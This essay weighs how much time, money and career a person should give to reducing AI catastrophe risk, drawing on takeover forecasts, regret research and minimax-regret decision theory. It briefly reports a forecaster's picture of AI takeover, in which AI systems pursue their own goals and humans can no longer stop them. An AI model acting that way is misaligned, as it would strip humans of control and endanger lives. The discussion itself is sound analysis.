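# How much time and money to give to reducing AI risk: regret of inaction, moral duty and the costs of activism

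## The question, the risk and what one person can do

Some people who build AI systems, and many more who only read about them, believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning that it kills most or all people or permanently takes control from them. Anyone who believes this has to decide how much of their limited time, savings and career to give to making the catastrophe less likely. Other people usually have a claim on these too. Philosophers have argued for decades about how much a person must give up to prevent great harm, mostly with famine and poverty in mind. Psychologists have studied the fear of later wishing one had done more, which often drives this decision.

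In *Giving Up on Saving the World*, Gordon Seidoh Worley (2026) explains why he has stopped trying to protect the world from superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human), 25 years after resolving to do so at age 19. For much of that time he worked at startups and spent nights and weekends on the problem. Then he wrote a philosophy book to help the people doing the technical work. By November 2026 he had a larger role at his job and was still recovering from a concussion, and the most useful work had moved into politics, which he had long avoided. He still writes to his representatives and calls them. He has given up only the idea that he will be the one to save the world, and he cites ozone depletion and acid rain as dangers that many people averted together.

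Vael Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, shares the fear but made the opposite choice, founding the advocacy group Humans in Control and working full-time in grassroots advocacy. Gates thinks there is little time left to slow AI down, too few people are acting on this, and campaign groups need money within weeks. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can), tells people already in the field to drop projects that will not produce results within six to twelve months. He argues that most of them should press for a pause by lobbying the AI companies, the California government or, after a serious enough incident, the US federal government. Someone with an unrelated job who followed this advice fully would resign, live on savings and lobby every day until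 the money ran out.

The question is how many hours, how much money and how large a change of career a person should give to reducing AI risk, and what they should give up to do so. This report calls all of this "activism", from one letter to a full-time job. The answer depends on who is asking, because ten hours a week from an engineer at a leading AI company will not achieve the same things as ten hours from a primary school teacher. Many of the people asking are closer to the teacher, with work in another field, some savings and a family. Their hours come out of evenings with their children or out of sleep, and their money out of a pension or a house deposit. A change of career is harder to undo than a gift of time or money. Someone who donates too much in March can donate less in April, while a doctor who leaves medicine at 30 may not easily get back in.

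### Best, required, or enough to live with

When people ask how much they "should" do, they are often asking three things at once.

One question is which option would have the best results. Nobody knows the results in advance, so the usual way to compare options is by expected value, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing 5,000 deaths has an expected value of five lives saved. The person's own losses count in this sum, but only alongside everyone else's.

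Another is what morality requires, meaning what a person would be wrong to refuse. Philosophers call an act supererogatory when it is good to do but not a duty, and the standard example is running into a burning house to rescue a stranger. A woman can therefore consistently agree that quitting her job to lobby for a pause would do the most good and deny that she has a duty to do it.

She can also ask what she would be content to have done. The answer is partly a prediction about her own feelings, and it depends on her temperament and on how events turn out. She might do everything she is morally required to do and still feel regret, while a neighbour who does nothing might feel none.

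Worley's essay shows how easily an answer to one question can replace an answer to another. He writes that giving up is okay because it is not up to one person to save the world. This is plausible as a claim about what one person's effort achieves, but he also uses it as permission and comfort, and those uses need more support. A person can owe a share of a joint effort even when the effort would succeed without her. Worley seems to accept something like this, since he keeps writing the letters. The same substitution happens in the opposite direction. If Gates is right that campaign groups are badly short of money, a donation to them may do unusual good, but it takes a further argument to show that any particular reader must donate.

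### How likely, and how soon

In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, with a warning about the danger of superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), then posted that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, as quoted in *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026). He considered current risks low, according to *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026).

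Paul Christiano estimates a higher risk, and sooner. He used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, where he invented the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and he recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he spoke of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that by takeover he means AI systems pursuing their own goals and running things as humans do today, when anyone who tried to stop them would be about as effective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon after. A week later, speaking in a personal capacity, he called the risk over the next year "more like" 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers race ahead without precautions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board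 member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if the industry does not slow down.

The most discussed forecast that month of AI timelines (how soon AI will match or surpass the best human experts) came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that during 2027 an AI company will probably reach the point where it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Less than three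 months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% even in the group's most aggressive model.

These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down, but that may already be changing. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) collects reports that, at the end of November, Anthropic delayed training its next model over safety concerns.

Other forecasts from around the same time are far lower. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts in May and June about the chance of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert put it at 0.08% by 2030 and 1% by 2050 if AI progress is slow, and at 1% and 5% if progress is rapid. In September the institute put a version of the question to four leading AI models, which have become about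 as accurate as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Their median forecast, reported in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), was 0.01% within twelve months, 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050.

| Who, and when in 2026 | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September | AI kills all humans | over 10% within a decade |
| Christiano, November | AI takeover | about 10% within a year |
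| Expert panel, May–June, if progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people | 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 |
| Four AI models, September | AI kills at least 10% of people | 0.01% within a year, 0.47% by 2030 |

For the coming year, Christiano's number is a thousand times the AI models' number. Some of the gap comes from definitions, because his number includes takeovers that kill fewer than a tenth of the world's people and theirs does not. Some may come from dates, since METR published its estimate in November, after the others had answered. These two differences probably don't account for a factor of a thousand. The rest looks like plain disagreement, which is not new. In an earlier project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group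 at 0.12%.

One good reason to raise the low risk estimates is that the panel behind them also expects slow progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected that most of the panel would not agree that AGI exists until 2050, assuming they agree before 2100. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts against events and found that nearly everyone had expected progress to be slower than it was. Superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting world events, were among those who expected the slowest progress. In December 2024, over a thousand AI researchers were surveyed on when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and their median guess was about 2054. By October 2026 AI had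 solved hundreds of important open problems. But underestimating the speed of progress doesn't mean the panel also underestimated the danger. A reader who accepts Todd's point has grounds to use the panel's risk figures for rapid progress, which go no higher than 1% by 2030.

All of these numbers are judgments rather than measurements. Weather forecasters can check how often it rains when they say 10%, but nobody can run that check on human extinction. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that a percentage from someone with Hubinger's job title sounds like expert knowledge when no field has a record of predicting such an event. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his research on neural networks, partly agrees. Harford quotes him calling 10% "not unreasonable" and adding that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. The AI forecasters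 have a similar problem. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that researchers don't yet know how far the forecasters' accuracy on ordinary questions carries over to unusual ones.

These complaints about the numbers are fair, but people still have to decide what to do. Someone who refuses to name a probability and carries on as before is acting as if it were small. No individual can settle the dispute between Christiano and the panel, so it makes more sense to check whether a plan would be sensible both if the risk were 1% by 2030 and if it were 10% in the next year than to rely on one set of forecasters being right.

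### From a conversation to a jail cell

The things a person can do range from those that require almost no sacrifice to those that require a great deal. They are easiest to order by sacrifice, though this is a poor guide to how much each achieves.

In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) lists seven projects for people who cannot switch jobs and advises picking one and starting this week. He works at 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit. His argument is based on public opinion. He says most Americans, Europeans and Australians already consider the pace of AI dangerous, but few rank it among their most important issues, so politicians can ignore it. He thinks that if it became a top priority, the US government could stop a race to superintelligence without much difficulty, because only a few thousand experts know how to pursue it and the work needs enormous buildings at known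 locations.

Wiblin first suggests talking candidly to friends, family and colleagues. People judge which views are reasonable by listening to those they trust, and one of them may later take a full-time job in the field. Next he suggests posting one's views on social media, repeatedly if necessary. He believes that bot accounts there are giving officials and journalists a false picture of what the public wants, though he admits that nobody knows for sure who pays for them. His third suggestion is to contact elected representatives by letter, by phone or in person. He thinks they take contact seriously when a constituent has clearly put effort into it. He describes each person's effect as modest. His large claims are about millions of people acting at once, while someone deciding what to do with a free evening controls only their own actions.

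People can also donate or volunteer, in almost any amount. Gates argues that grassroots groups have received far less money than other parts of the AI safety field, and may be its most underfunded area given the urgency. Most of the groups in Gates's round-up wrote their own descriptions, which nobody independent checked, so donors need to check the groups themselves. Volunteering one evening a week takes perhaps 150 hours a year, compared with about 2,000 for a full-time job.

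There is little middle ground between those two figures, and they differ in more than hours. In a comment under Worley's essay, Vladimir Nesov reasons that if nothing he does matters, then giving up does not matter either, so he may as well keep taking steps in the right direction. He sees the main divide as between working full-time and working steadily in the background, because someone in the background has no organisation to work within and finds it harder to stay motivated.

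For people considering a full-time commitment, 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* sets out the main routes, including technical safety research, government policy, computer security, expertise in AI hardware, work on China, grantmaking and advocacy. Some recommended paths don't require an interest in machine learning, such as operations management (keeping an organisation running) and "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary). A banker who earns to give may stay in the same job, so the main sacrifice is the money donated.

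For people who work at an AI company, the largest step may be to quit, as the Anthropic researcher did in September. Quitting means giving up a high salary and any influence they had over colleagues. Anyone can take part in civil disobedience, which means deliberately breaking the law in public as a protest, for instance by blocking the doors of a company's offices. It can lead to arrest, a criminal record or jail. A few protesters have instead gone on hunger strike, which is usually legal but puts their health at risk.

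## What people regret, and when: the evidence

People who could do more about AI risk sometimes imagine regretting in ten years that they didn't. A common belief is that people at the end of life regret what they didn't do far more than what they did. The more precise claim in the research behind this belief is that mistaken actions hurt more at first and failures to act hurt more in the long run. If that is right, people who choose based on how they will feel next month will do less than their older selves would have wanted. The claim about short-term regret has held up better than the claim about long-term regret.

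### The 1994 studies

The claim comes from *The Temporal Pattern to the Experience of Regret*, by the Cornell psychologists Gilovich and Medvec (1994). They began with two observations that seem to conflict. In an earlier experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people read about two men who each missed out on $1,200, Mr George because he switched his shares from one company to another, and Mr Paul because he thought about switching and didn't. Of those readers, 92% expected George to feel worse. Yet when people talk about the biggest regrets of their lives, they tend to mention things they never did.

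In their first study, a telephone survey, they asked 60 adults from the Syracuse phone book which they regretted more, the things they had done or the things they hadn't, and 45 (75%) chose the things they hadn't. This might only have meant that people have more failures to act to look back on, so the researchers asked another 30 adults, around Chicago, to compare their single greatest regret of each kind. Twenty-one (70%) felt worse about the failure to act.

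In the second study, 77 people described their biggest regrets in their own words, without hearing anything about action or inaction. They were retired professors, nursing home residents, students, and clerical and custodial staff. Judges who didn't know the hypothesis sorted the 213 regrets, and failures to act outnumbered actions by 63% to 37%.

Studies 3 and 4 used a story about two students who are only moderately happy at their university. Dave stays, Jim transfers, and both come to wish they had done the opposite. Of 80 undergraduates, 76% thought Jim would feel more regret when he first learned of his mistake, but 64% thought Dave would feel more in the long run. The results were nearly the same when separate groups answered the two questions. These answers show what students believe about regret, which may differ from what people feel.

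The 84% figure comes from the fifth study, in which researchers approached 32 adults at bus stops, laundry rooms and other public places in Ithaca, New York. Each recalled their most regrettable action and most regrettable failure to act, both from the past week and from their whole life. For the past week, 17 regretted the action more and 15 the inaction. For their whole life, 27 regretted the inaction more and five the action, which gives the split of 84% to 16%. The figure therefore rests on 27 people in one college town, though it is often repeated as a fact about human life. The near-even split for the past week also gives little support to the other half of the claim, that actions hurt more at first, which came from the stories.

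Gilovich and Medvec offered several explanations for why people might come to regret inaction more than action over time. People repair their bad actions, for instance by divorcing someone they shouldn't have married. The fears that held someone back also seem smaller later. Cornell graduates about three and a half years out of college thought an extra course would have disrupted their lives less than current students thought it would disrupt theirs. And people can keep imagining good results from an action they never took, whereas the consequences of a bad action are finite.

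### Larger samples, smaller effects

*Revisiting the temporal pattern of regret in action and inaction* (Yeung, 2021; journal version Yeung and Feldman, 2022) is a preregistered repeat of four of the five studies, with 988 online participants. The table gives the size of each effect as V, which is 0 when answers split evenly and 1 when everyone gives the same answer.

| Question | Gilovich and Medvec | Yeung |
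|---|---|---|
| Own regrets in general (Study 1) | 0.50, inaction worse | 0.25, inaction worse |
| Dave and Jim, at first (Study 3) | 0.53, action worse | 0.23, action worse |
| Dave and Jim, in the long run (Study 3) | 0.28, inaction worse | 0.15, inaction worse |
| Dave and Jim, at first, separate groups (Study 4) | 0.53, action worse | 0.24, action worse |
| Dave and Jim, in the long run, separate groups (Study 4) | 0.24, inaction worse | 0.10, inaction worse |
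| Own regrets, past week (Study 5) | 0.06, about even | 0.05, about even |
| Own regrets, whole life (Study 5) | 0.56, inaction worse | 0.04, about even |

Three of the designs replicated, with effects about half as large. In Study 5, where participants recalled two real regrets and compared them, the tendency to regret inaction more disappeared. Self-reporting alone doesn't explain this, because participants in Study 1 also reported their own regrets. But they were asked about regrets in general, which people can answer from the familiar saying without thinking of any particular event.

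Yeung suggests that "action" may mean different things in different studies. Jim changes course, whereas someone recalling a regrettable action may only have done something rather than nothing. Sepehrinia, Nejat and Baniyaghoub (2023), in *Impact of Actor's Initial State of Engagement in a Course of Action*, tested this distinction with stories about money, courses, jobs and parties, and analysed answers from 162 people in Iran. Participants expected action to bring more regret than inaction when a character switched from one company or course to another, but expected no clear difference when the character started from nothing. If this is right, someone who quits a steady job to lobby for a pause is more likely to feel early regret than someone who starts volunteering on a free evening.

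In another attempt to repeat Study 5, Richardson and Gilovich (*A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets*, 2023) used an exhibit at a psychology museum in Chicago. Visitors wrote down one action and one failure to act that they regretted, either from the last few days or from their whole lives, then hung their card on one of two pegs to show which they regretted more. The museum collected 2,600 usable cards in a year. Among visitors asked about the last few days, 58% regretted the action more. Among those asked about their whole lives, 51% did, which is close to an even split.

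So actions weighed more heavily in the short run than in the long run, as the theory predicts, but failures to act never outweighed them. Richardson and Gilovich call this a partial replication. They suspect that many of the visitors were children, who have had little time to develop lifelong regrets. A group of teenagers in 1994 had also split evenly. Age probably can't explain Yeung's result, though, because people who take paid online surveys are adults.

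Other surveys have also found that regrets of action and inaction are about equally common. Mike Morrison and Neal Roese telephoned 370 American adults and asked each to describe one regret. LAist, a Los Angeles news site, reported that actions and inactions came up equally often, although people had held on to regrets of inaction for longer. Overall, regrets of action seem to fade somewhat with time, and over a lifetime people seem about as likely to be troubled by something they did as by something they didn't do.

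### Painful or wistful

A regret can be common without hurting much. Kahneman accepted that people look back on things they never did, but thought most of these regrets were wistful and not very troubling. A man may wonder now and then about the band he never joined without suffering over it. Gilovich and Medvec thought such regrets could cause real pain.

Gilovich, Medvec and Kahneman (1998) then worked together on *Varieties of regret*, which used three studies to compare the emotions that go with each kind of regret. Regretted actions mostly brought "hot" emotions such as anger, while regretted failures to act brought wistfulness, which includes nostalgia, and despair, which includes misery. Each side was therefore right about some regrets. Someone told that they will regret not having acted still doesn't know whether to expect wistfulness or despair.

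In *What Makes for the Most Intense Regrets?* (2016), Towers, Williams and colleagues asked 500 New Zealanders to describe the greatest regret of their lives and rate its intensity from 1 to 9. Of these, 54% named a failure to act, but regrets about actions were more intense, averaging 6.3 against 5.7. This gap nearly disappeared once the researchers accounted for the subject of the regret and whether the decision had broken the person's own rules. The regrets were about 22 years old on average, and older failures to act were no more painful than recent ones.

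That counts against the idea that the pain of inaction grows over the years, though the study has limits. Each person answered only once, so the study couldn't track how individual regrets changed over time. Fewer than a quarter of the people invited returned the survey, and 126 of those who did said they had no regrets. *Investigating the content and correlates of undergraduate students' academic regrets*, a study of students on a large computer science course, had a similar result for intensity, with regrets about things students hadn't done slightly milder than regrets about things they had.

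In New Zealand, the most intense regrets were about decisions that broke one of the person's own rules, such as always putting family first. Their intensity averaged 6.4, against 5.4 for other regrets. Regrets about family, friends and partners were also more intense than regrets about work, money or education. Both effects were moderate, but larger than the difference between regrets about acting and regrets about failing to act.

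### Duties, hopes and other people

Regrets also differ in the standard a person failed to meet. Davidai and Gilovich (2018), in *The ideal road not taken*, distinguish the "ought self", the person one has a duty to be, from the "ideal self", the person one hoped to become. A woman who promised to look after her sick brother and didn't has failed to live up to her ought self. If she meant to become a scientist and never applied to university, she has failed to live up to her ideal self. In six studies, people's most enduring regrets were more often about failing to live up to the ideal self.

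Part of the reason is that people act faster to deal with a failed duty, and the regret eases once they apologise or make amends. Broken duties may still matter as much, and hurt as much at the time. In *The Temporal Pattern to the Experience of Regret*, regrets that involved harm to another person were more often about actions, while most failures to act were failures of self-fulfilment.

For someone worried about AI, a lot depends on whether they see helping as a duty or an ideal. Worley's resolution at 19 to protect the world was closer to an ideal than to an ordinary duty, and a person could fall short of it for decades without wronging anyone. Someone who thinks they owe their representative a few letters can write them this week. In The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, Gilovich and Davidai suggest that people who care most about their duties think twice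 before seizing the moment, and that adventurous people led by their ideals may be happier if they go ahead.

The subjects people regret most are fairly consistent, although their order changes. In Morrison and Roese's survey, romance came first (18%), followed by family (16%), education (13%) and career, according to HealthDay's *When Americans Think of Regrets, Love Tops List* (2011). *Past and future regret and missed opportunities* recounts Roese and Amy Summerville's earlier analysis of 11 studies, which put education first and career second. Older people interviewed in Turkey also often mentioned education, and some blamed family pressure or early marriage for ending their schooling, according to *Life satisfaction, regret, and death reflection among older adults in Turkey*.

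Regrets about neglecting a cause hardly appear in these studies. In the 1994 interviews, 21 regrets were about missed education, 15 about too little time with friends and relatives, and 13 about missed romance. The researchers made a category for every common theme, and none was about politics, charity or public service. The closest category in Morrison and Roese's survey was "community", which comes tenth of twelve in the list in The Good Men Project's *What Do Men Regret Most?*.

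People in these surveys report regretting neglected relationships far more often than neglected causes, perhaps mostly because few people have a cause to neglect. Almost everyone has a family, while a random sample of 370 Americans probably includes very few who have considered giving up a career to prevent a catastrophe. The New Zealand result on broken rules is a reason to think that such people could keenly regret failing to act, if one of their rules is to help when they can. The surveys give good grounds for expecting to regret neglected relationships, but little evidence about how a committed person would feel about neglecting a cause.

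### Whether people can predict their regret

Anyone who acts now to avoid regret later is relying on a forecast of their own feelings. The best-known evidence that people forecast regret badly comes from Gilbert, Morewedge and colleagues (2004), in *Looking forward to looking backward*. They asked subway riders how they would feel if they missed a train narrowly or by a wide margin. Riders expected to regret a near miss much more, but those who had just missed their train reported no more regret than those who had clearly missed it. Students who played a game for a prize also overestimated how much they would regret narrowly losing. The researchers concluded that people are good at avoiding self-blame, and that those who pay to avoid future regret may be buying "emotional insurance" they don't need.

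One weakness of the game was that the losers were offered a consolation prize. Fernandez-Duque and Landers (2008), in *Feeling more regret than I would have imagined*, ran a similar game without one. Students tried twice to rank household products by price, chose the attempt they thought was better, and then either learned that the other attempt had been right or imagined learning it. On a scale with a maximum of 225, those who imagined a narrow loss expected regret of about 104, while those who experienced it reported about 146. In a card game that followed, 78% of those who had actually lost refused to risk their winnings on another card, compared with 33% of those who had only imagined losing.

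This is the reverse of the earlier result, but it comes from the 69 students who remained after the researchers excluded those who suspected a trick. Many of the excluded students had been told of a narrow loss, and they reported less regret than the students who believed it. Including them would have made the gap smaller.

Other experiments suggest that the error depends on the situation and on when regret is measured. In *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect*, Sevdalis and Harvey found that people overestimated their regret after a failed negotiation, but slightly underestimated it when they received their coursework marks. In *Cold Anticipated Regret versus Hot Experienced Regret*, Chun, Park and Thomas (2019) found that regret straight after eating something unhealthy was weaker than people had expected, and also weaker than the regret they felt later. A researcher who measured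 only the immediate regret would have concluded that people overestimate how much they will regret such choices.

The newest evidence is about emotions in general. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) had 209 people predict how they would feel the next day and over the next week. They predicted well which days would be better or worse than usual, and their errors for a single day were small. But they overestimated their bad feelings for the coming week by 16 points out of 100, compared with how they felt from moment to moment. A second group of 69 people slightly overestimated their reactions to the most unpleasant event they expected that day.

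The longest forecast in these experiments covers about a week, and the stakes were catching a train, a small prize or a grade. No participant predicted at 35 how they would feel at 60 about a career they had turned down. People may well overestimate that kind of regret, but these results can't show that they do.

### From personal regrets to AI risk

Nearly all of this research concerns personal choices whose results people lived to see. Someone who left school, or never asked someone out, can plausibly imagine how a different choice would have changed their life. Someone who never volunteers for an AI campaign can't easily do this, because one more volunteer will almost certainly not decide whether a catastrophe happens. Regret also seems to depend heavily on responsibility. Only 10 of the 213 regrets in the 1994 interviews were about events outside the person's control, and Gilovich and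 Medvec remark that people may curse their bad luck but rarely regret it. Yeung's participants assigned more responsibility for actions than for failures to act, in both the short and the long run. People who did nothing about AI might therefore respond to a disaster with grief or anger but feel fairly little regret.

They might also feel a lot of regret because they could never check what their help would have achieved. In the experiments in *The One That Got Away* (2022), people were more likely to feel regret when they did not see how the rejected option would have turned out. People who can't see the result have to rely on their beliefs about it, and they tend to overestimate the option they almost chose. After an AI catastrophe, someone who nearly took a policy job could imagine that they would have written the memo that changed a minister's mind. They could feel intense regret while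 greatly overestimating what they could have done.

Regret probably also depends on what the people around someone are doing. Vaccination studies reviewed by Sepehrinia and colleagues find that people expect to regret skipping a vaccine more than having one. One explanation is that doctors treat vaccination as normal, so refusing stands out. By the same reasoning, a primary school teacher whose friends never think about AI would feel less regret about doing nothing than an engineer whose friends have all left their jobs to work on safety. The engineer's stronger fear of regret would then come partly from their social circle, and would not show that their help was worth more.

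The findings about the "long run" may not apply to AI risk either. The regrets in New Zealand had lasted 22 years on average, while Christiano fears a takeover within three years. Nobody will be left to look back if AI kills everyone, and if it doesn't, people who gave little may have less reason to wish they had given more.

People who give a great deal can also have regrets of inaction. Gilovich and Medvec point out that every action implies a failure to act. A man who joined the Navy at 18, for example, also failed to do whatever he would have done at home. They therefore classified each regret as action or inaction according to what the person emphasised. If a father spends every weekend for five years campaigning against AI companies and later regrets not spending those weekends with his children, his regret would count as one of inaction. In the 1994 interviews, regrets about too little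 time with friends and relatives outnumbered regrets about time spent badly by 15 to 4.

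## Whether avoiding regret is a good reason to act

Even if psychologists had shown that people suffer for decades over what they failed to do, we would need a further argument that anyone should act to avoid that suffering. People who worry about AI often leave this argument half-stated. For example, *Do you work at an AI lab?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that urges employees of AI companies to quit, warns those who stay that their conscience will not forgive them and that "in your last dying moment you will be engulfed by sorrow".

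Applied to anyone deciding how much to give, the full argument goes like this:

1. A person who does little will regret it deeply if an AI catastrophe comes.
2. A person who does a lot will regret it only slightly if no catastrophe comes.
3. People should make their worst possible regret as small as they can.
4. So people should do a lot.

Hardly anyone states the premise about worst regrets, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

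### Two outcomes out of four

The prediction of deep regret fails if AI kills everyone, since nobody would be left to feel it. It fits a slower takeover better, because survivors might live for years under systems they can't remove.

A defender could reply that the argument doesn't depend on anyone feeling regret, because doing nothing would be a terrible mistake whether or not anyone lived to regret it. That may be true, but it is already a judgment that people ought to do more, which the argument was supposed to prove.

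Predicting that a person who does a lot will regret it only slightly is even less safe. Suppose a woman of 36 believes that AGI is two years away, so she campaigns full-time and puts off having children. No catastrophe comes, and at 41 she finds she can't conceive. A man in the same campaign spends his pension and can't get back into his old profession. Both could easily regret these losses for the rest of their lives. People in the surveys report far more regrets about family and work than about neglected causes.

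The argument also leaves out two of the four possible outcomes. A person can do little and see no catastrophe, or do a lot and see the catastrophe come anyway. If one more campaigner rarely makes the difference, nearly every campaigner will face the second outcome if the catastrophe comes, and some will wish they had spent those years with the people they are about to lose. The same form of argument would then support the opposite conclusion, that everyone should stay at home, because people who campaigned through the last good years will regret it deeply if a catastrophe comes, while people who spent those years with their families will regret it only slightly if none does.

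A person may also be wrong about which action helps. One commenter under the LessWrong post put the chance that AI kills everyone at over 50%, but still advised worried employees to stay. The commenter argued that the company would probably replace them with people almost as good at the work who cared far less about the danger, and that worried employees could do more from inside when the time came to press for a pause. If that commenter is right, employees have more reason to fear regretting a decision to quit than a decision to stay.

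Finally, the premise about worst regrets doesn't account for how likely each regret is. A man who plays the same lottery numbers every week will bitterly regret skipping the week they come up, but skipping was still a reasonable choice given the odds. The premise also applies to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and nobody can give most of their life to more than one cause. To choose among them, a person has to consider which disaster is most likely and where she could help most, as well as what she would regret.

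### Savage's rule

Decision theorists have a respectable version of the premise about worst regrets. The American statistician Leonard Savage introduced it in 1951, and it is now called minimax regret. "Regret" here means the gap between the result a person gets and the best result any of her options would have given in the same circumstances, not a feeling. She works out the largest gap each option could leave her with and chooses the option for which that gap is smallest.

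The invented scores below rate how well things turn out overall for a woman choosing between full-time work on AI risk, modest work and none. Her effort might make no difference, either because no catastrophe was coming or because one was coming whatever she did.

| Option | Result if her effort matters | Result if it does not | Largest regret | Expected value at a 1% chance that it matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
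| Full-time work | 90 | 60 | 40 | 60.3 |
| Modest work | 40 | 85 | 50 | 84.55 |
| Nothing | 0 | 100 | 90 | 99 |

If her effort matters, full-time work is best, and she would have a regret of 50 for modest work and 90 for doing nothing. If it doesn't matter, doing nothing is best, and she would have a regret of 40 for full-time work and 15 for modest work. Her largest possible regret is therefore 40 for full-time work, 50 for modest work and 90 for doing nothing. Full-time work has the smallest of these, so she chooses it under the rule.

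Maximizing expected value leads to the opposite choice. If there is a 1% chance that her effort matters, doing nothing has an expected value of 99 (1% of 0 plus 99% of 100), while full-time work has an expected value of only 60.3. Doing nothing remains the best option until the chance reaches about 27%. Modest work is best between there and a third, and full-time work is best above that. Minimax regret favors full-time work at any of these probabilities, including one in a billion, because it doesn't use probabilities.

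Expected value can sometimes favour full-time work, though. If full-time work scored 9,000 instead of 90 when it mattered, because it saved a great many lives, its expected value at a 1% chance would be 149.4, far higher than that of the other options. A person can therefore have good reasons to give a lot without relying on minimax regret.

Critics often call the rule too pessimistic. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, answers that they are confusing it with the theory of games against an opponent, as if nature were out to harm the person choosing. His rule counts only what her choice could change. If a catastrophe made every result in the first column 1,000 points worse, the regrets would stay the same. Anyone who uses the rule to argue for activism therefore has to show that a person's own effort could make a large difference to a catastrophe, not just that the catastrophe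 would be horrific. Savage did lose confidence in such rules for other reasons, and in the preface to the 1972 edition he counts them among statistical devices he considers ill-founded.

### An option nobody takes

The more serious problem appears when the woman gets another offer, a very well-paid job at a company that is making the danger worse. The job scores 150 if her effort makes no difference and -100 if it does. Real offers like this exist. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls helping with research that makes the most advanced AI more powerful "one of the gravest mistakes a person can make". The woman agrees and would never accept the job. The offer still changes her regrets, because the best available result if her effort makes no difference is now 150 instead of 100.

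| Option | Regret if her effort matters | Regret if it does not | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time work | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Modest work | 50 | 65 | 65 |
| Nothing | 90 | 50 | 90 |
| The lucrative job | 190 | 0 | 190 |

The job has the largest regret of all, so the rule excludes it. But modest work now has the smallest, so her choice moves from full-time to modest work because of an offer she was always going to refuse. She is like a diner who orders the chicken instead of the fish, hears that there is also steak, and switches to the fish.

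Decision theorists say such a rule violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that adding an option nobody chooses should not change the choice among the others. They have known since Savage's original paper that minimax regret violates it, and *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) describes the failure as very widespread. Ranking options by expected value satisfies the condition. At a 1% chance that her effort matters, the job has the highest expected value of the four options, at 147.5, so she would turn it down only if she had a moral objection to the work or gave a much lower score to the harm it could do. But adding the job doesn't change the expected values of the other three options, so it can't change their order.

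This counts against the rule because, in hearing about the job, she learned nothing new about AI risk, how much good she could do, or what her family needs. If full-time work was the right choice on Monday, a recruiter's email on Tuesday is no reason to do less. She could avoid the problem by leaving out every option she would never take, but she would then need some other way to decide which options belong on the list, and that decision could determine the answer.

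Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats the rule's dependence on the menu as a sign of ambiguity, meaning that the person choosing can't attach definite probabilities to the possible outcomes. On this view, the dependence is part of how people choose in that situation, not simply a blunder. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) replaces the independence condition with a weaker one, under which new options may change the choice only if at least one of them would be strictly the best in some circumstances. The lucrative job can change her choice under this condition because 150 is the best result when her effort doesn't matter. A job scoring -100 and 95 would never be the best option, so adding it would leave her regrets for the other options unchanged.

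Their main defence is that calculating expected value requires probabilities, and sometimes nobody has credible ones. The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, criticises "incredible certitude", which includes exact predictions based on assumptions that nobody can support. He wants researchers to report the range that the evidence allows and then choose sensibly within it. He points out that decision theorists agree on little beyond avoiding any option that is never better than another and sometimes worse. All three of the woman's original options pass that test, so it doesn't help her choose between them.

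This is a good defence when people really know nothing about the probabilities. Forecasts of AI catastrophe differ by a factor of a thousand, but the woman's decision depends on the chance that her own effort would make the difference. She may have no idea whether that chance is one in a hundred or one in a million and still be confident that it is below 27%. With these scores, doing nothing is best at every probability below 27%, so minimax regret applied to that range gives the same answer as expected value. The rule favours full-time work only if she treats herself as completely ignorant. With higher stakes, the ranking could change within the range, and Manski's approach would then be more useful to her.

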